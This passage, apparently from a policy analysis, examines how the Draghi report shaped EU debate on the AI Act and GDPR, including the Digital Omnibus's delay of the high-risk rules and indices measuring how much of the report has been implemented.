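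Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, correctly described the result as a rise of about 20% in the cost of data. But he used it to support his claim that legal uncertainty over public web data delays AI in Europe, which the study did not examine. That claim may well be right. A company established in the EU must follow the GDPR even when the people in its data are Americans, while an American company that uses Americans' data to serve Americans need not. This puts European developers at a disadvantage, though neither the report nor the study quantifies it.

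### Where the two laws overlap

A 2025 European Parliament study examines how the AI Act interacts with the GDPR and other digital laws, and some of the overlaps are clear from the laws themselves. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan must do two assessments. The GDPR requires it to assess the risks to the people whose data it uses. The AI Act requires it to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a different authority from the one that enforces the GDPR. If the system leaks customers' data, the bank has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the leak also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act, the system's provider generally has 15 days to report it to a market surveillance authority.

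Lawmakers foresaw part of this overlap, and the AI Act lets the second assessment merely supplement the GDPR assessment on points the latter already covers. The two assessments also have different subjects, since a lending model can handle personal data properly and still discriminate against single mothers. A shared form and a single contact point would save the bank work without weakening either law, but dropping one of the assessments would do some harm.

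Bias testing produces a real conflict. A company that wants to know whether its software treats ethnic groups differently usually needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR forbids it to use unless an exception applies. The original AI Act created an exception, under strict conditions, for high-risk systems but not for others. Companies with less dangerous products therefore had less legal room to check them for discrimination. Draghi's paragraph on the two laws has no example as concrete as these and would have been more persuasive with one.

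### Does regulation explain the lag?

Bruegel objects that Europe's technology gap is older than both laws. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, regards regulation as a main cause. Bruegel is right about the past, because both laws came too late to cause much of the gap that Draghi measured.

There is still evidence that the GDPR has done harm since it began to apply. In their survey of earlier research, Demirer and colleagues list findings that it reduced investment in technology ventures, drove some apps off the market and made the advertising business more concentrated, though one study found no short-term effect on the internet's infrastructure. Most of this evidence is consistent with Draghi's argument, but it concerns apps, websites and advertising, which are built around personal data. Many of the industrial uses of AI that he most wants to promote, such as running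 factories or power grids, depend much less on personal data.

Draghi's conclusion also needs an explanation of why rules that apply to everyone in the European market would hurt Europeans most. The most likely explanation is that an American start-up can grow at home and deal with EU law once it has lawyers and revenue, while a European one faces the same law from its first day. This would give American companies an advantage even if every regulator were fair. For AI developers, though, that advantage is probably modest compared with American AI companies' lead of more than eight to one in venture capital.

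### The legal remedies

Draghi's proposals for the two laws are milder than his criticism. Several extend things that the laws already contained.

| Draghi's proposal | What the laws provided when he wrote |
|---|---|
| Simplify the GDPR and enforce it in the same way everywhere | One text, with 15 areas open to national rules |
| Remove overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act | Partial reuse of GDPR assessments |
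| Coordinate national AI sandboxes across the EU | At least one sandbox per member state by August 2026 |
| Review the main AI rules quickly and regularly, for example every three years | A general review of each law every four years |
| Give more relief to small companies and extend it to somewhat larger ones | Some relief for small companies, mostly in the AI Act |

The extension to larger companies matters most for scale-ups. EU law generally stops treating a company as small or medium-sized once it has 250 employees, so a developer can lose its exemptions just as it begins to grow. Part A goes further and suggests excluding small companies from any digital rules that only large ones can follow. Such an exclusion would need care in AI, because a company with 20 employees can sell a hiring system that screens a million applicants.

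Draghi also wants a general principle that the more specific law automatically prevails when two EU laws conflict. At present, the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from a few exceptions such as the one for bias testing. Under his principle, a developer could argue that the AI Act is the more specific law for AI and overrides the GDPR wherever they conflict. Companies would gain certainty, but people could lose some privacy rights without lawmakers having voted to remove them.

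In its passages on AI, the report does not call for repealing or pausing the AI Act or the GDPR. The closest it comes to calling for a pause is a general recommendation in the governance chapter that the Commission "postpone initiatives" that are particularly harmful to competitiveness or innovation. Draghi does not mention AI there, and "initiatives" most naturally means new proposals, not laws already in force. He first called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules a year later, in a speech in September 2025.

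## What later documents took from the report: simplification, delay and deregulation

People who cite Draghi on the AI Act and the GDPR often use "simplification" for four different changes. Lawmakers can simplify a duty, for example by letting a company report a data leak on one form instead of three. They can harmonise enforcement, so that a hospital gets the same answer from the authorities in Munich and Milan. They can delay a duty without changing its content, or remove it, which is what most people mean by deregulation.

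Delaying, simplifying and removing rules save companies very different amounts. If complying with the high-risk rules would cost a company €300,000 a year, a 16-month delay saves it €400,000 once, after which it pays the full annual cost. Simplifying the rules lowers the annual cost, and removing them ends it. A delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, because they have already spent money that their competitors can keep for longer. Draghi's 2024 proposals for the two laws would mostly have simplified and harmonised them, with some extra relief for smaller companies.

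### The Competitiveness Compass

The European Commission's *Competitiveness Compass for the EU* turned the Draghi report into a five-year programme on 29 January 2025. It cites Draghi for the claim that well-designed decarbonisation policies are "a powerful driver of growth" and on the need for more resilient supply chains.

Its main AI measures are about building and using the technology:

- AI Factories, which open public supercomputers to AI developers
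- an Apply AI Strategy to spread AI through industry and public services
- separate strategies for AI in science and for making more data available
- a Cloud and AI Development Act, the law Draghi had proposed for his computing measures
- possibly a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, to coordinate research and industrial uses

Neither the Compass's passage on AI nor its list of innovation measures names the AI Act or the GDPR as a problem. The Commission thus began with Draghi's industrial policy and left his criticism of the two laws for later. Timing may have played a part, since the AI Act's first duties took effect four days after the Compass came out.

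The Act would still constrain some of the AI adoption that the Apply AI Strategy promotes. The strategy's target sectors include financial services, healthcare and justice, and the Act classes some uses in all three as high-risk. A bank that follows the Commission's advice and adopts AI for lending decisions takes on some of the heaviest duties in EU digital law.

### Draghi's speech of September 2025

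Draghi went much further at the Commission's conference on the report's first anniversary, on 16 September 2025. He called for "a radical simplification of GDPR", covering both the EU law and the requirements member states had added. He complained that the only changes then proposed would ease record-keeping and extend some exemptions from small companies to medium-sized ones.

Draghi said that the AI Act's first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications". He also said that the code of practice for general-purpose models, which most major developers had signed, and the Commission's August guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". But he wanted the EU to pause the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks".

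In 2024, Part A's only example from the AI Act was the compute threshold for general-purpose models. A year later, Draghi had no complaint about the rules for those models and objected to the high-risk rules instead. The general-purpose rules had applied for only six weeks, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them, so he had little evidence of what they cost. The difference was that companies could now read in detail what the law required of them. If guidance was enough to settle his worries about general-purpose models, it might do the same for high-risk systems. That is a good reason to delay the high-risk rules until the guidance is ready, but not to pause them with no end date.

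Draghi's condition for ending the pause is also hard to meet, because nobody can observe the drawbacks of a rule that does not apply. Regulators could learn something from sandboxes and from companies that comply early, but he did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

In the same part of the speech, Draghi said he wanted authorities to enforce the rules through "ex post assessment", judging models by what they can do in practice and the risks they have already shown. This got less attention than the pause, but it was the most far-reaching idea in that part of the speech. He may only have meant that authorities should concentrate on systems already in use. Taken literally, though, the principle would replace the checks that providers of high-risk systems must complete before a sale. Those checks are the core of the Act, and removing them would go much further than what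 he had asked for in 2024.

Others had asked for a delay before Draghi did. Kroet and Genovese, in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, reported that the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, had requested a "two-year clock-stop" in July 2025. The same month, more than 50 organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now and the consumer federation BEUC, warned against reopening or delaying the Act and wrote that simplification "should build on hard-won legal protections, not dismantle them".

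Kroet and Genovese also reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had announced a "digital omnibus" for December that could ease the burden of the EU's technology laws, including its AI rules. The package came out two months after Draghi's speech and included a delay to the high-risk rules.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as two main bills, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the GDPR and several other digital laws. Together, the bills contained all four kinds of change.

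| Kind of change | Example from the proposals of November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Simplifying | One EU portal where a company can report the same security incident under several laws |
| Harmonising enforcement | The AI Office, instead of national authorities, supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model |
| Delaying | High-risk duties begin once standards or other guidance are ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest |
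| Removing | Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI |

The GDPR bill also addressed the problem of public web data, which Draghi had raised in September. It would confirm that developers can rely on "legitimate interests" when they train AI on personal data, provided they respect certain safeguards. Europe's data protection authorities had already accepted this in principle in December 2024, so the change would mostly remove doubt. Under a more significant change, information would count as personal data only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person, so the GDPR would no longer cover some data held by some companies.

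Draghi wanted to delay the high-risk rules until people understood their drawbacks, which leaves open whether the rules should ever apply in their present form. The Commission instead proposed waiting for technical standards, which European standards bodies had failed to finish on time. It assumed that the duties were sound and that companies lacked the means to carry them out.

Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and set fixed dates. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It does not include the GDPR changes, which were in a separate bill.

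| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the annex, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

Companies got a delay of 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products, compared with the two years that the company heads had requested. Draghi had first singled out these postponed rules in 2025. The rules for general-purpose models, which he had used as his example in 2024, became enforceable on schedule on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

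The Draghi report did not recommend the postponement, and Draghi's 2025 speech was only one of several influences on it. Large companies had asked for a delay before he did, and the standards were late. Kroet and Genovese noted that it was still unclear in most member states which authority would supervise businesses. US President Donald Trump was also threatening tariffs on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies. Draghi gave the idea more authority, but the Commission could well have proposed a delay without him.

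### Whether the omnibus amounts to deregulation

The clearest case for calling the omnibus deregulation concerns machinery. Ståhl and Romani, both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) that the omnibus took machinery and its AI safety components out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never triggers the emergency brake. Without the Act's duties, there may be no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

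The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate EU law on machinery. Ståhl and Romani call the time until then a limbo. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

The duties for AI in machinery would originally have begun in August 2027, and other products now have until August 2028 anyway. If the Commission meets its deadline with equally strong safeguards, workers will get them only about a year later than planned, and manufacturers will deal with one law instead of two. The omnibus will then have delayed and simplified the rules. If the safeguards arrive late or are weaker, it will have removed a protection. Ståhl and Romani are right that the outcome now depends on a text the Commission does not have to adopt for almost two years.

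Silicon Continent, a newsletter on Europe's economy co-founded by the economist Luis Garicano, complains by contrast that the omnibus leaves the substance of the rules untouched. For most high-risk systems this seems right. A company that sells hiring software will have much the same duties from December 2027 as it would have had from August 2026. If Draghi is right that the cost of such duties holds back young companies, the delay should help them only briefly. The omnibus even added a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people.

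But the delay also means that job applicants and borrowers will go 16 months without safeguards that the EU had promised them. And because lawmakers moved the deadline only days before it arrived, companies may reasonably expect them to move it again. Companies that count on another delay will prepare less, which will make an extension look more necessary as December 2027 approaches.

### How much of the report the EU has carried out

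The most quoted measure of progress comes from the European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a Brussels think tank. Its analysts divided the Draghi report into 383 recommendations and compare each one with the measures the EU has adopted.

| Date | Fully implemented | At least partly implemented |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 11.2% | 31.3% |
| January 2026 | 15.1% | 38.8% |
| July 2026 | 15.7% | 41.3% |

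The first row comes from Eunews (2025), which reported on EPIC's first audit. The later figures come from Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026) and Colliander's *Två år efter Draghirapporten* (2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid. The EU had fully carried out about 43 recommendations after one year and 60 by July 2026, but only two of those 60 were completed in the last six months of that period.

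Another 42% were "under way" in July. In *The Draghi report, two years on*, a blog post for Spain's central bank, Díez Catalán (2026) explains that these have political backing but no binding rule or working instrument yet. He finds that reforms advanced where governments felt a shared urgency. The share of defence measures at least partly in place rose from 22% to 53% in ten months, while digitalisation lost momentum. Money was often not the obstacle, since by his count 92% of Draghi's proposals on regulatory simplification need no new public investment.

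In *The 11% that shook Brussels*, EPIC's director, Nestoras (2025), answers several objections to the index. He concedes that experts must use judgement to score measures, but says that common coding rules and peer review keep the scores consistent. He also concedes that one year was early for a verdict, and presents the first result as a baseline. His weakest answer is on why the index weights all recommendations equally. He replies that it is not meant to set priorities, but people quote the total as a grade for the whole programme, even though a new advisory body can count as much as a reform of Europe's capital markets.

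*Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026), from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, gives a higher implementation rate than EPIC does: 30% across 567 recommendations by 1 May 2026. It gives partial credit for partial measures and more weight to legally difficult ones. EPIC's July score would be close to this, at about 28.5%, if EPIC gave half a point for each partly implemented recommendation. Institut Montaigne also found that two-thirds of the progress came from steps the Commission could take without agreement among the member states. It expects the rate to reach 60% by the end of 2027, which would require governments to settle many of the disputes they have so far put off.

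In *Competitiveness the European Way*, Nestoras (2026) examined 27 of Draghi's measures for AI and other advanced technologies, using data from December 2025. Seventeen concern capacity, such as computing power, chips and skills, six concern rules and the single market, and four concern companies' use of technology. He found the most progress on capacity, above all in semiconductor policy, and the least where member states had to coordinate or companies had to change what they buy. The Cloud and AI Development Act was still only a plan when he wrote in March 2026, although under the Compass it was due to be proposed by the end of that month.

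Institut Montaigne gives low figures for the same fields, 23% for computing, AI and cloud and 17% for semiconductors. Nestoras, by contrast, considers semiconductors the success story. One possible reason for the difference is that Institut Montaigne counted only measures taken after the Draghi report came out, and the EU's main semiconductor law dates from 2023.

Nestoras also says Draghi's core argument is about poor implementation, coordination and scale, not a lack of funding. This is a loose reading, since Draghi's report asked for extra investment of about five percentage points of GDP a year, but it suits a study whose main recommendation is that Europe carry out the strategy it already has.

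Neither index measures whether the changes to the AI Act made Europe more competitive. Institut Montaigne says it measures legal steps, not their effects, so a new fund counts as complete once lawmakers approve it, whatever its size. The postponement of the high-risk rules is hard to classify in any such index because it responds more to Draghi's 2025 speech than to his 2024 recommendations.

### The envoy's blueprint and Draghi's position in 2026

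The Commission's next plan for AI came from Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former co-chief executive of SAP. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes him as an unpaid adviser whose term runs until 31 March 2027 and who suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the American software company C3.ai. He had planned to report in March 2027 but presented a first blueprint on 30 November 2026 because AI was advancing quickly.

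The blueprint contains ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. Six are for sectors: health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. The other four cover AI models, governance, computing power and semiconductors. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes that the plan is not binding and that the public can comment until 22 January 2027.

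Neither The News International nor EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) mentions Draghi when describing Snabe's proposals, so any influence has to be inferred from their content. The resemblance is close in industrial policy. Snabe's six sectors all overlap with the ten fields in which Draghi wanted Europe to develop specialised AI, and both want companies to share more data. Snabe's goal for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing power has a nearer source in Schnitzer's group, which proposed the same share in September 2026. The Draghi report set no such goal.

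Snabe lists simplified rules as one of four conditions for faster progress, along with data sharing, targeted financing and the certification of AI models. Euronews adds that he wants certification to be faster. Certification checks a model in advance, so it departs from Draghi's 2025 idea of judging models by the risks they have demonstrated. It could still save companies money if one certificate replaced several assessments, but it would add a burden if they needed it on top of the existing ones.

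Draghi returned to AI in Aachen on 14 May 2026, when he received the Charlemagne Prize for services to European unity. In *Speech at the ceremony to award the International Charlemagne Prize*, Draghi (2026) complained that large parts of the economy were "entangled in layers of regulation", but he did not mention the AI Act or the GDPR when he discussed AI. He said that AI required "industrial mobilisation on a scale not seen in generations", with huge investments in energy, semiconductors, computing and capital. He warned that the US was on course to spend about five times as much as Europe on building data centres by 2030. He blamed Europe's slow response on its decision-making, in which committees "dilute and delay" what leaders have agreed, and proposed that willing countries go ahead without the rest.
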